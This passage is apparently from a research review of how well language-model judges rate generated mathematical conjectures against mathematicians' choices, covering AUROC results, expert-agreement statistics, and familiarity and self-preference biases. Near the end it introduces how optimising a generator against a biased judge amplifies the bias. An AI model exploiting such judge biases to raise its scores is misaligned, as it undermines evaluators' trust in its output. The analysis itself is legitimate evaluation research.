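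A model that disagrees with this panel of raters is not necessarily wrong about mathematics. In one of the two batches of generated problems, the second-highest average, 75.3, went to a problem by Mistral 7B that gives two pairs of simultaneous equations and asks for the remainder when d is divided by i. The problem is contrived, and it is also faulty, because the equations as printed give d = 11.4 and i = 3, which leave no whole-number remainder. In the other batch, a problem whose answer comes from the sequence 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, the start of the triangular numbers, averaged 53.3. Many mathematicians would probably rank these two the other way round, though the raters may have enjoyed solving equations, and the averages are imprecise with only 15 ratings each.

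A larger version of the pilot, with specialists rating generated conjectures, would be more informative than further work on contest problems. It would need about 67 conjectures to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.336 at the usual 5% significance level. With 15 specialists rating each conjecture, the 1,005 ratings would cost nearly 17,000 dollars, assuming ten minutes per rating and 100 dollars an hour. The researchers would also have to find 15 people able to judge each conjecture.

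## Models and mathematicians compared on research mathematics

The largest comparison of a language model with mathematicians uses choices that mathematicians had already made, which avoids the expense of fifteen specialists for every conjecture. Gangloff checked whether Qwen2.5-32B, shown only a theorem's statement, gave higher ratings to the Mathlib theorems that people had singled out than to others in the same subfield.

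### Theorems that people had singled out

The table gives the AUROC of the model judge alongside that of scores computed from Gangloff's measured features.

| Score | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, from the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features of the statement | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| Features of the statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge combined with all the features | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

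The full set of features beats the judge on every label, but conjectures have no proof, so the fair comparison is between the judge and the features of the statement alone. The judge does much better than those features on marked theorems, which contributors present as the main results of a file. These theorems differ from others mostly in their proofs, since adding the proof's features to the statement's raises the AUROC by 0.108. The judge achieves most of that gain without seeing a proof, perhaps because its training text contains many examples of the kind of statement mathematicians work towards.

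The judge does about as well as the statement's features on listed theorems and slightly worse on named theorems. Gangloff gives no confidence intervals for these differences. With only 414 listed theorems, a gap of 0.014 could easily be noise.

Gangloff also showed the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, which raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05. With the proofs, the judge matched the full features on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on listed ones. Adding the features to the judge raised the AUROC by another 0.014 to 0.041, depending on the label. The judge and the features therefore put different pairs in the wrong order, and a program that ranks proved theorems should use both.

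There is less reason to combine the judge with the features for conjectures, because most of what the features add comes from the proof. For Mathlib, Gangloff doesn't report results for the judge combined with only the statement's features. For arXiv papers, that combination did no better than the judge alone.

The arXiv test uses statements in ordinary mathematical prose and asks which results a paper stated in its introduction. The judge ordered pairs correctly with probability 0.669 (95% interval 0.665 to 0.673), while features of the statement, such as the number of symbols and hypotheses, reached 0.529, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. If the judge's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, a cutoff that admits a tenth of the other results catches only about a quarter of those in the introduction. The judge did slightly better, at 0.702, on 1,418 papers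 posted after its release.

Authors also make a judgment when they choose which results to include in the introduction. That choice predicts which results later papers cite by number with an AUROC of 0.588, and the model judge, which sees one statement at a time, reaches 0.591. Both are weak predictors. The authors' figure rises to 0.625 when combined with whether they called the result a theorem, a proposition or a lemma, and adding the judge and the features raises it by another 0.025.

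Some mathematicians agree with the model more than others. Gangloff split each prolific author's papers into two halves and measured how closely the author's choices followed the model's ratings in each half. The two measurements correlated at 0.41. The same model could therefore be a fairly good filter for one mathematician and a poor one for a colleague.

The Mathlib figures overstate the judge's ability in one respect, because most theorems that nobody singled out are minor lemmas, which are easy to rank below a landmark. Gangloff also paired singled-out theorems with lemmas from the same file, usually of similar length. The judge ranked the theorem higher in 65% of these pairs, and the fitted features did so in 59% to 62%. A generator told to write interesting conjectures presumably produces few obvious lemmas, so 65% may be a better guide than 0.759 to how well the judge would rank the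 generator's output.

Both of Gangloff's judges date from 2024. The larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, also judged from the statement alone and scored 0.723 on marked theorems, 0.829 on listed ones and 0.804 on named ones. These scores come from the sample of 24,000 theorems, so they are not comparable with the table. Subtracting the gain from seeing proofs suggests that Qwen would have scored roughly 0.72, 0.78 and 0.75 on the same sample without them. On that estimate, Llama, with twice as many parameters, did better on listed and named theorems but no better on those contributors had marked. Two models from different companies can't establish a trend, but a stronger model may improve mainly at recognising results that are already well known.

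### Definitions and dull variants

The judge's AUROC on definitions was 0.549, close to chance. The features available when someone writes a definition did little better, at 0.609. Gangloff also tried to predict which of the 7,577 definitions in Mathlib on 1 July 2024 would be among the most used in the current version. A definition's form did not improve predictions that already accounted for how often people had used it by that date.

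A conjecture about a concept that the generator has just invented is worth attention only if the concept is, and the judge has shown almost no ability to tell which concepts are useful. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program should keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it helps to state and prove.

The judge also did poorly on the dull variants described earlier, ranking the real theorem first in only 45% of groups. Features that Gangloff fitted for this task reached 62%. That may not mean a formula judges quality better than the model, because nearly all of the features' success comes from one kind, surprisal, which measures how improbable the statement is, per token, under a language model given the text before it in the file.

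A contributor who has decided to prove a theorem first writes the definitions and lemmas it needs. This makes the theorem more predictable to a language model reading the file than a variant inserted in the same place. The feature therefore detects which statement the contributor wrote, whether or not it is more interesting than the variant.

Gangloff confirmed this with pairs of a real theorem and a lemma from the same file. When the model read the text before the theorem and then scored both statements, the theorem was less surprising in 70% of pairs. When it scored each statement after the text that came before it in the file, the theorem was less surprising in 54%. Most of the advantage therefore came from scoring both statements at the theorem's position in the file. A new conjecture has no file leading up to it, so position can't help rank conjectures.

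Without the text before the theorem, the fitted features succeeded on 33% of groups, as reported earlier. The judge succeeded on 34% of the same groups, so the features have no advantage over it. The features did worst on special cases. When Gangloff fitted them without special cases and without counts of arguments, which reveal how a variant was made, they scored the special case above the real theorem 84% of the time.

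The judge's figure also has problems. Qwen2.5-32B, the main judge, wrote the variants too, so it may have favoured its own phrasing. The variants were also filtered. The model wrote 21,486, of which 13,420 compiled in Lean and differed from the original. An automated prover, given the original as a hint, then proved 6,238 of these. Only a quarter of the generalisations passed this last stage, compared with more than half of the trivial variants. The judge was therefore comparing the real theorem mostly with variants that follow easily from it, and it still chose a variant in most groups.

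### Three models and one mathematician

Direct comparisons of models and mathematicians as judges of program-written conjectures are few and small. In the one by LaHue and colleagues, a mathematician's scores for 15 conjectures correlated at 0.60 with the model judge's scores and at 0.58 with a separate model score for how closely each conjecture matched a known theorem. The rubric rewarded relevance to that theorem, so the mathematician and the judge may have agreed mainly on how closely the conjectures resembled known results, but 15 conjectures are too few to tell.

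Kambhamettu and colleagues asked three models from 2026 for preferences instead of scores. For each of 30 papers, each model compared two conjectures, one by an agent that built a Theorem Evolution Graph and one by an unguided agent. The models preferred the graph agent's conjecture in 50 of the 90 verdicts and the unguided agent's in 29, with 11 ties. The graph agent won 63% of the untied verdicts, and each model preferred it by a similar margin (17 to 9, 17 to 10 and 16 to 10).

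The models preferred the graph agent's conjectures on significance (66% of untied judgments), ambition (64%) and insight (63%), but only 32% of untied judgments favored them on plausibility. The overall verdict therefore depended on how the judges weighed bigger claims against a greater risk of being false. Nobody has proved any of the conjectures, so it is too early to say whether the judges struck the right balance.

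A pair of conjectures about the game Wythoff Nim illustrates this choice. Two players take turns removing tokens from two piles, taking either any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. A player who must move from (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7) or (6, 10) loses against perfect play. The n-th such position is (⌊nφ⌋, ⌊nφ²⌋), where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the brackets mean rounding down.

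Both agents started from a paper that alters the game by declaring finitely many positions to be wins or losses regardless of the rules. It proves that, far enough out, the losing positions still follow the old pattern, shifted by a whole number. Both agents asked whether the same holds for m-Wythoff Nim, a family of games in which players may also take slightly unequal numbers from the two piles. Both ran simulations and found that whole-number shifts didn't fit.

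The unguided agent concluded from this that the phenomenon extended no further and went back to the ordinary game. It tested 406 alterations whose changed positions form a rectangle, and conjectured a sharper version of the known theorem for such cases. The graph agent recorded the failure and kept following references. Two citation steps away, it found a 2009 result by Urban Larsson that a restricted set of alterations of m-Wythoff Nim produces a fractional shift. It worked out a formula for the fraction, checked it against Larsson's cases and some random alterations, and conjectured that every finite alteration of every m-Wythoff game gives a shifted pattern of this kind. The conjecture allows a few exceptions, whose number grows only logarithmically with the number of positions.

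The models preferred the graph agent's conjecture. A more general statement isn't always more interesting, as the dull generalisation of Euclid's theorem showed, but this conjecture's general case behaves differently from the original because the shift is no longer a whole number. The conjecture also explains two theorems that had looked separate. These are reasons to think the models chose well. But the unguided agent's conjecture may be safer to work on, and no mathematician compared this pair because the paper was not among the 12 that the study's expert reviewed.

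The 63% is also less certain than it looks, because the three models' verdicts on a pair are not independent. Counting every verdict separately gives p = 0.02, but counting each paper once gives p = 0.13.

Further experiments, judged only by models, tested where the advantage came from. Giving a graph-building agent the papers found by the graph agent instead of those found by the unguided agent made no difference (52% of untied verdicts). When the graph agent and an unguided agent had the same papers, the graph agent won 64% of untied verdicts in one comparison (p = 0.07), and a new run with the graph won 58% in another (p = 0.36). This suggests that comparing theorems helped more than choosing what to read, though neither result is conclusive.

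A test on nine papers compared the full graph with a version that listed the same theorems without connections. The full graph won 6 of the 18 comparisons, lost 4 and tied 8. A judge that ignored the content would produce about as many ties.

### Agreement on nine papers out of twelve

The expert compared both conjectures for 12 papers without knowing which agent wrote each one, and preferred the graph agent's on 8 of them. This is 67%, close to the panel's 63%, but the 95% interval runs from 39% to 86%. Choosing at random would favor the graph agent on at least 8 of the 12 papers about 19% of the time.

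The expert's choice matched the panel's majority on 9 of the 12 papers. Raw agreement of 75% is hard to interpret, because two judges who both tend to prefer the same agent will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same proportions of answers but chose independently of the other. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

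Kambhamettu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 but not how the panel's majority split on these 12 papers. A split of 7 to 5 in favour of the graph agent reproduces that kappa. By chance, the expert and the panel would both choose the graph agent on 8/12 × 7/12 of the papers, or 38.9%, and both choose the unguided agent on 4/12 × 5/12, or 13.9%. The expected chance agreement, p_e, is therefore about 0.528, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.47. No other split without ties gives this value. The 7 to 5 split also reproduces the reported Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, a similar measure.

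On that split, the expert and the panel agreed on the graph agent for six papers and on the unguided agent for three. The expert alone chose the graph agent for two papers, and the panel alone chose it for one. Two judges who chose each agent as often as these did, but whose opinions were unrelated, would agree on at least nine papers about 15% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with the models sharing much of the expert's taste or very little of it.

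The expert is an author of all 12 papers and chose them as the ones whose follow-up conjectures would be easiest to assess. The expert is therefore well informed about these papers, but they cover only a narrow area of algebra, while the other 18 are mostly about combinatorics and computer science. The paper identifies the expert only as a collaborating mathematician. One of its three authors, Daniel Krashen, is a mathematician, but the paper doesn't say whether he was the expert. Someone involved in the study might guess which agent wrote a conjecture, because the graph agent's conjectures tend to be broader, and this would make the blinding less effective.

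### Scientists rating machine-written ideas

Studies in other sciences have much larger samples, but they cover research ideas, not conjectures. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses based on the problem in a scientist's own recent paper. Each scientist rated five of the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt the idea. In all, 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science returned 25,139 sets of ratings. The researchers left out arXiv, where most mathematicians post their papers, because models have trained on so much of it.

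Three models from 2025 also rated the hypotheses, and none of their ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. The models scored most hypotheses a little above the middle of the nine-point scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

A correlation of 0.35 with one person's rating is close to the agreement between conference reviewers. Bao and colleagues also examined 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 if ratings are normally distributed. But the models did no better than chance at identifying which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. The strongest of the three judges was right in 43% of pairs for novelty and 41% for feasibility. Bao and colleagues attribute such results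 to near-identical ratings. A judge that gives both hypotheses the same score can't match the scientist's preference, which would explain figures below 50%.

The scientists were also biased. They were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, although they found these less novel. If the expert on the Theorem Evolution Graph shared this bias, it would probably have favored conjectures close to the expert's papers. In the Wythoff Nim pair, only the unguided agent's conjecture stayed close to the original. The expert's preference for the graph agent is therefore a little more persuasive than the 8 to 4 count alone.

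Smaller studies have compared experts with one another as well as with models. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 105 computer scientists make over 6,000 blind comparisons of machine-written ideas, and tested 14 model judges against those comparisons. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 paid participants with graduate degrees each compared one of ten pairs of machine-written research reports, with five people per pair. *IdeaScientist* (2026) had two experts score 50 proposals by nine systems.

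| Study | Model with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 72.6% (best of 14 models) | 56.8% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% | 58% |
| *IdeaScientist* | r = 0.51 to 0.59 (best three models) | r = 0.56 |

The models seem to agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other, which can happen even if the models' judgment is no better than an expert's. If five experts split four to one over a pair, two of them picked at random agree 60% of the time, while a judge that sides with the majority agrees with 80% of them. In *The Alien Space of Science*, experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Given their votes, a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched 72% to 78% of individual verdicts. The model's 68% agreement is a good result by that standard, although ten pairs is a very small sample.

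The comparison in *IdeaScientist* is less favourable to the models. *IdeaScientist* compared each model with the average of two experts, which is less noisy than one expert's score. If single experts correlate at 0.56, a third expert would correlate with the average of the other two at about 0.63, by the same reasoning that gives the Spearman–Brown formula. A judge that knew each proposal's true average expert score would reach about 0.85. Even the best three models fell slightly short of the estimate for a third expert, though this result is uncertain because the sample had only 50 proposals.

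The two percentages from Chen and colleagues measure slightly different things. The model's figure is a "soft accuracy", while the experts could also answer that two ideas were tied or both bad, which gave them more ways to disagree. Most of the 14 models matched the experts less than 70% of the time, and the gap was clearest on feasibility. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have trouble spotting ideas that look plausible but have weak methods. With conjectures, the equivalent mistake would be overrating a statement that sounds right but fails on closer inspection.

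In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a panel of models rated the novelty of 98 proposals in natural language processing. The rank correlation between its ratings and expert ratings was about 0.39, which differed from the human reference by 0.008. However, the sample was small and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.30 to 0.25, so the models might be much worse than a human reviewer or noticeably better.

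Raw agreement can mislead here too. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two annotators and two specialised model judges chose between a generated idea and a real one. The citation-impact model agreed with the annotators in 46 of 60 cases (76.7%), and the originality model in 43 of 60. The researchers treat this as support for using the models in place of people. But two judges who chose independently, each picking the same source 80% of the time, would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Without a kappa, or at least the proportion of times each judge chose each source, it is hard to know how much of the agreement comes from the ideas.

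Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. Blinded reviewers in *IdeaTaste* (2026) rated proposals by language-model agents below human work for soundness, contribution, feasibility and expected success. They also labelled the agents' proposals AI-generated more often, by 46 and 49 percentage points in two comparisons. Reviewers who recognise machine-written text may mark it down for that reason alone, so a model judge may disagree with them only because it lacks that bias. This bias matters less when both ideas come from models, as in the Theorem Evolution Graph study.

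Bao and colleagues improved on the standard judges by training Qwen3-14B, a small model, on the scientists' preferences. On biology hypotheses it had not seen, it predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher in 69% of pairs for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. All three exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, though the reviewers were judging whole papers. A judge of conjectures could learn from mathematicians in the same way, but it would need thousands of ratings. The two studies of generated conjectures collected 27 in total, 15 scores from one mathematician and 12 choices from another.

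## Whether model judges reward familiar statements

Twenty-seven expert ratings are far too few to show whether model judges share a systematic bias. The bias that would do most harm to a search for new mathematics is a preference for statements that sound familiar. The charge against model judges runs like this:

1. A model rates a statement more highly the more familiar it looks.
2. Statements look familiar because they are famous.
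3. A new conjecture has no past, so it can't be famous.

A model judge therefore undervalues new conjectures, and the most original ones above all.

If model judges do favour familiar statements, the harm depends on whether they mark some new conjectures down more than others. A judge that marked them all down by the same amount would still rank them correctly, and whoever ran the filter could lower the pass mark. But some new conjectures look more familiar than others, so the bias could distort the ranking. For example, a dull generalisation of Euclid's theorem reads like a textbook, while a conjecture about a newly defined object may be unlike anything in the model's training text.

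### Surprisal

Surprisal, which came up earlier as a measure of how improbable a statement is, also shows how familiar a text looks to a language model. It is the average, over the n tokens of the text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it:

S = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the text's surprisal S is 0.14. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, S is 1.46. Many studies instead report perplexity, e^S, which carries the same information.

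Gangloff measured the surprisal of Mathlib's statements, with the theorems' names hidden, under Qwen3-8B-Base, a general language model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in writing Lean proofs. The table gives the probability that a theorem people singled out is less surprising than another theorem in its subfield, and the probability that the model judge rates it higher than the other.

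| | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less surprising to Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.509 | 0.702 | 0.705 |
| Less surprising to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 0.517 | 0.608 | 0.642 |
| Rated higher by the judge, from the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |

People therefore tend to list and name theorems that are familiar to a general language model. But the judge can't be rating familiarity alone, because it orders three in four pairs of marked theorems correctly, and surprisal is useless there. On ordinary research papers, the features of the statement, including surprisal, barely beat chance, and the judge did much better. Surprisal under another model only approximates what is familiar to the judge, but a judge that relied mostly on familiarity would be unlikely to beat it by this much.

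Familiarity may still account for part of a rating. On named theorems, low surprisal alone comes within 0.062 of the judge. Gangloff doesn't report how closely the judge's ratings follow surprisal across individual theorems, which would be the most direct evidence of whether ratings rise with familiarity.

### Knowledge of the canon

The judge beats the computed features most clearly on curated lists. In the sample of about 24,000 theorems where it was also given the proofs, it beat the features by 0.046 to 0.061, depending on the list. Llama-3.1-70B, which was given only the statements, had a similar lead on the lists combined (0.829 versus 0.775).

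Gangloff considered whether the judge was just recalling famous statements. If so, its lead over the features should have been widest on landmark theorems, present on named results, and absent on the undergraduate curriculum. Instead, the lead was about the same on every list, but the judge trailed the features on named results by 0.023 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.042). Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, meaning the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. Measuring a theorem or its proof could not supply this knowledge about the mathematical community.

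This reading is plausible, but the evidence doesn't separate knowledge of the canon from mere familiarity with it. Textbooks repeat the undergraduate curriculum more often than almost any other mathematics, so a judge that rewarded familiarity would also lead on that material. The result on named theorems is better evidence that the judge doesn't reward familiarity, but it is a little shaky, because in another comparison in the same paper the judge is only 0.018 behind the features, with an interval that includes zero.

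Some of the information a model judge has about a theorem is a legitimate reason for a high rating. Mathematicians value a theorem partly for its history, such as how long the problem stayed open and how many attempts failed. Gangloff notes that none of the computed features records this history, but a judge trained on text about Fermat's Last Theorem can use it. A conjecture newly generated by a program has no such history, so the judge loses this part of its advantage over the computed features.

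In another of Gangloff's experiments, the judge's knowledge helped it predict which missing theorems curators would later add to their lists. Gangloff reconstructed the lists as they stood on four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, and tested how well the judge and the features predicted the later additions, which numbered 46 to 133 per date. The judge scored 0.845 to 0.891 and the features 0.802 to 0.853, with the judge ahead on every date.

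The additions that the judge ranked highest included Roth's theorem, from 1953, and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, from 1961. The curators were adding long-established results that the judge had already seen in training, so its rankings need not show foresight. Its training text may also have included the files that contain the lists. Gangloff therefore treats the test as a forecast of curation more than of research.

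### Papers posted after the model's release

A judge could also favour a statement because the paper containing it was in its training data. This is easy to test with papers posted after the model's release, which can't have been in that data. Qwen2.5-32B came out in 2024, so Gangloff collected 1,418 suitable papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, containing 21,532 results, and checked whether the judge still gave higher ratings to the results in their introductions.

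The judge did slightly better on these papers (0.702) than on papers from 2010 to 2018 in the same categories (0.674), with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.013 to 0.039. Recall of particular papers therefore doesn't explain its ratings.

Gangloff attributes the improvement to the sources. The older papers came from a dataset that omits any additional files a paper loads, so their proofs and cross-references are often incomplete. This may well explain why the computed features improved (from 0.526 to 0.590), but it is less clear why more complete sources would help a judge that reads one statement at a time. Authors may also write introductions differently now, perhaps with a language model's help, which would make their wording more predictable to a model. Gangloff did not test this.

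A new paper can still use phrases that are decades old, so the test doesn't rule out a preference for familiar wording. Authors tend to state the theorems in an introduction in standard terms because readers haven't reached the definitions yet, while later propositions can rely on notation from earlier sections. A judge that favored standard terms would therefore pick out the introduction's theorems even in a paper it had never seen. Since surprisal predicts so little in research papers, this preference probably explains only a small part of the judge's success.

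### Taste or fame

Curators and the people who name theorems also favour familiar statements, so a model judge with the same preference agrees with mathematicians. Whether this agreement is a merit depends on why mathematicians prefer familiar statements.

The preference for familiar statements may be a matter of taste. A statement that uses only common concepts is easy to understand, remember and apply. The Olympiad competitors in the study by Mishra and colleagues ticked a simple and elegant statement more often than almost any other reason for liking a problem. Gangloff's fitted weights favour low surprisal even when the length of the statement stays fixed, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the preference. Length could have contributed because listed and named theorems tend to have longer statements, and the words in a long statement help a model predict the ones that follow.

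A theorem may also be familiar to a model because it is famous. Once a theorem has a name and a place in the curriculum, many texts repeat it, and a model trained on those texts learns to predict it. On this account, the theorem became familiar because people chose it, so its familiarity doesn't explain why they chose it.

The marked theorems offer some support for fame as the explanation. Contributors choose them to summarise a file, and fame matters least in that choice. Among these theorems, the preference for familiar statements almost vanishes (0.509). However, the main result of a specialised file may need specialised terms, so the difference could also come from the purpose of each label.

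If fame is responsible, then surprisal indirectly records fame. This would weaken one of Gangloff's arguments for trusting the labels, that fame mostly adds noise because no feature records it. One could separate taste from fame by measuring surprisal with a model whose training text ends before a theorem became known, then checking whether mathematicians still favoured the less surprising statements. The 1,418 recent papers would suit this test, but for them Gangloff reports surprisal only in combination with other features.

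Many original conjectures sound familiar, although the charge also assumes that they don't. Erdős's question about unit distances needs only school vocabulary, and mathematicians worked on it for eighty years. The conjectures most at risk of being underrated for unfamiliarity are those about new concepts, because their statements contain new terms and the judge could barely distinguish useful definitions from the rest.

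### Predictable text in other settings

Evidence that model judges rate predictable text higher is stronger outside mathematics. *Play Favorites* (2025) traces the idea to Stureborg and colleagues, who found in 2024 that model judges tend to give higher scores to text with lower perplexity. Researchers often call this tendency familiarity bias.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Models from each family answered 194 general prompts, and a judge from each family compared the answers in pairs, for a total of 9,312 judgments. A good family will do well with every judge, including its own, so the researchers compared different judges' verdicts on the same answers. Counting a split verdict as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three, a difference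 of 7.6 percentage points. All four families did better with their own judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

Answers from a judge's own family were also much more predictable to it. Their average surprisal was 0.69, compared with 1.38 for other answers, so a typical token had a probability of about 0.50 instead of 0.25. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

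Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability caused the preference. Some other property could make an answer both easier for a judge to predict and better in its view, or judges may find some answers predictable because they are good. The study also did not cover mathematics.

Other studies suggest that predictability explains less. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) grouped the outputs of 12 models by how predictable each judge found them. If predictability fully explained why judges favour their own outputs, the preference should disappear among equally predictable ones. In the most predictable quarter, the preference was still clear on a programming benchmark (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference) but almost gone on a medical one (1.03). The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to draw a conclusion.

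Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, come closer to keeping the content fixed. They used multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages, so the same answer existed in English and in languages that models handle less well. When judges chose between an English answer and a foreign one, most favoured English, whether or not the English answer was correct. But the preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. In a comparison of English with Chinese, the judge favoured English even when the two answers had equal perplexity.

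When both answers were in the same language, judges were less accurate outside English, but the loss was smallest in mathematics and engineering. This is only mildly reassuring for conjectures, because these questions had right answers, and a judge that can work out the answer can rely less on how the text sounds.

### Own writing, length and confidence

A model's own writing is usually familiar to it, but not every model prefers its own writing when judging. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of similar quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had almost no preference, so the bias has to be measured separately for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most strongly, about as strongly as DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured its own.

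*Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, so researchers need an independent standard to measure self-preference. *M-GATE* (2026), a study of translation, compared each of three judges' scores with the average of the other two. On that measure, only the Google judge clearly favoured Google's models. But this method can't detect a bias that all three judges share, such as a preference for phrases typical of language models. A panel judging conjectures would have the same problem, because its models have all learned from the same mathematical literature.

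A one-line Lean statement leaves little room for personal style. In Gangloff's test with dull variants, the judge ranked the human statement first more often than chance, even though it had written the variants itself. Any bias toward its own phrasing was therefore too weak to cancel whatever made it favor the human statement.

Style can affect judgments more when conjectures are written in prose, especially when the generator adds a paragraph on why they matter. The bias can favour some conjectures over others when a batch mixes several models' work or includes human conjectures, but not when the same model wrote them all in the same style. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated several rounds of research and peer review by language models. The model reviewers overrated papers written by models and undervalued human papers that made a critical argument. The paper attributes this partly to a preference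 for certain linguistic features.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares 12 model judges with human labels and finds that, for most criteria and languages, a majority of the judges preferred the longer response more often than people did. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that fake references and rich formatting sway both models and people. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a confident tone among known biases but doesn't measure its effect.

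Biases toward confidence, references and formatting hardly apply to a bare formal statement, which has no tone. A bias toward length can apply, since every extra hypothesis makes a statement longer. But preferring longer statements is not clearly an error, because listed theorems have longer statements than unlisted ones in 60% of pairs, and named theorems in 65%. All of these biases could matter when conjectures are written in prose. The simplest way to reduce them is to rewrite every conjecture in the same plain format, without claims of importance, before it is judged.

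### A model grading its own counterexamples

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (October 2026) gives the clearest example of models judging the originality of their own mathematics. OpenAI models attempted 200 open conjectures, one from each of 200 randomly chosen papers. If a model failed, a stronger one tried next, for up to three passes per conjecture. The models proposed 70 counterexamples.

After a model found a counterexample, a new instance of the same model graded the counterexample's novelty on a four-grade scale. The lowest grade, "off-the-shelf", was for an example that any specialist would have on a standard list of things to try. The highest was for an object that nobody could reduce to known ingredients. The grader could search the web and was told to assume that the counterexample was correct.

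The models graded about 60% of their own counterexamples from the first two passes as off-the-shelf and the rest as standard constructions. In the third pass, they graded five out of six as nontrivial modifications of known objects, the second-highest grade.

The improvement may be real, since the third pass dealt only with conjectures on which two earlier attempts had failed. But the grader also changed, from versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra Pro, and the third-pass answers were the longest, which might raise a model judge's grades. The researchers say the grades agree with their own informal reading, but no expert checked them.

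Recognizing familiar statements helps a model judge novelty, since it should give them lower scores. The same recognition could help it judge whether a counterexample is standard but bias its judgment of whether a conjecture is interesting.

### An experiment with the content held fixed

None of these tests changes how familiar a statement sounds while keeping its worth fixed. Awuni and colleagues say a stronger experiment would vary predictability while keeping quality fixed, and nobody appears to have done this for mathematics.

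*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes an attempt to test with stories whether model judges reward familiar text. The researchers tried to produce pairs of stories by the same model, similar in length and quality, that differed in how predictable they were. Asking the model for less predictable writing didn't make its writing less predictable. Other methods did, but they also damaged the stories, and raters preferred the more predictable story in 6 of 8 pairs. The pairs failed the quality check, so the researchers never showed them to the judges.

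Comparing famous texts with imitations doesn't show whether a judge rewards familiarity either. In *What is Good?* (2026), a DeepSeek model gave famous literary passages an average score of 9.3 and imitations of their style 7.8. The model could have scored the famous passages higher because it recognised them or because they were better written, and the researchers say their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

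Familiarity is easier to test for in mathematics, because two statements can have the same content but different wording. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which may be equal. An equivalent version is that every whole number greater than 1 is the average of two primes, which again may be equal, since 2n = p + q exactly when n = (p + q)/2. The second version is much rarer in print.

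An experiment could present famous and obscure conjectures, each written in both standard and unusual vocabulary. A judge that rated only the content would give both versions the same score. A judge that rewarded fame would score the unusual versions of famous conjectures lower, if it failed to recognise them, but not those of obscure ones. A judge that rewarded familiar wording would score the unusual versions lower for both famous and obscure conjectures.

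A proof assistant could check that each version follows from the other. This check works better for open conjectures than for theorems, because any two proved theorems are trivially equivalent, since both are true. The experiment could be small. If the difference between a judge's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on Gangloff's scale from 0 to 9 (an invented figure), about 71 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of half a point.

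Equivalent statements can differ in value because a good formulation can matter a lot, as Gauss's notation did. Mathematicians should therefore rate the same statements, with each person seeing only one version of each. If a model judge marked the unusual versions down no more than the mathematicians did, it would have no bias of its own.

The amount of rewording also matters. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms made judges less likely to prefer their own answers, but that the preference returned when the researchers removed stylistic differences more completely. An experiment that tests only one degree of rewording could give misleading results.

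Gangloff's dull variants already provide some of the material for this experiment, since they include trivial rewordings, many of them already proved. An easy first version would compare the judge's rating and the surprisal of each original with those of its rewordings. However, the judge model wrote the rewordings, and they may differ little from the originals in vocabulary.

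## What happens when conjectures are optimised against a judge

Any bias in a judge does more damage the harder a program searches for high scores. The damage is smallest when the judge only filters a batch, as in FAR's last stage, because people still read a varied selection. It is greater when a program writes many conjectures and keeps only the highest-scoring one. It is greatest in training, which changes the generator so that it produces more of whatever scores well.

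### Keeping the best of many

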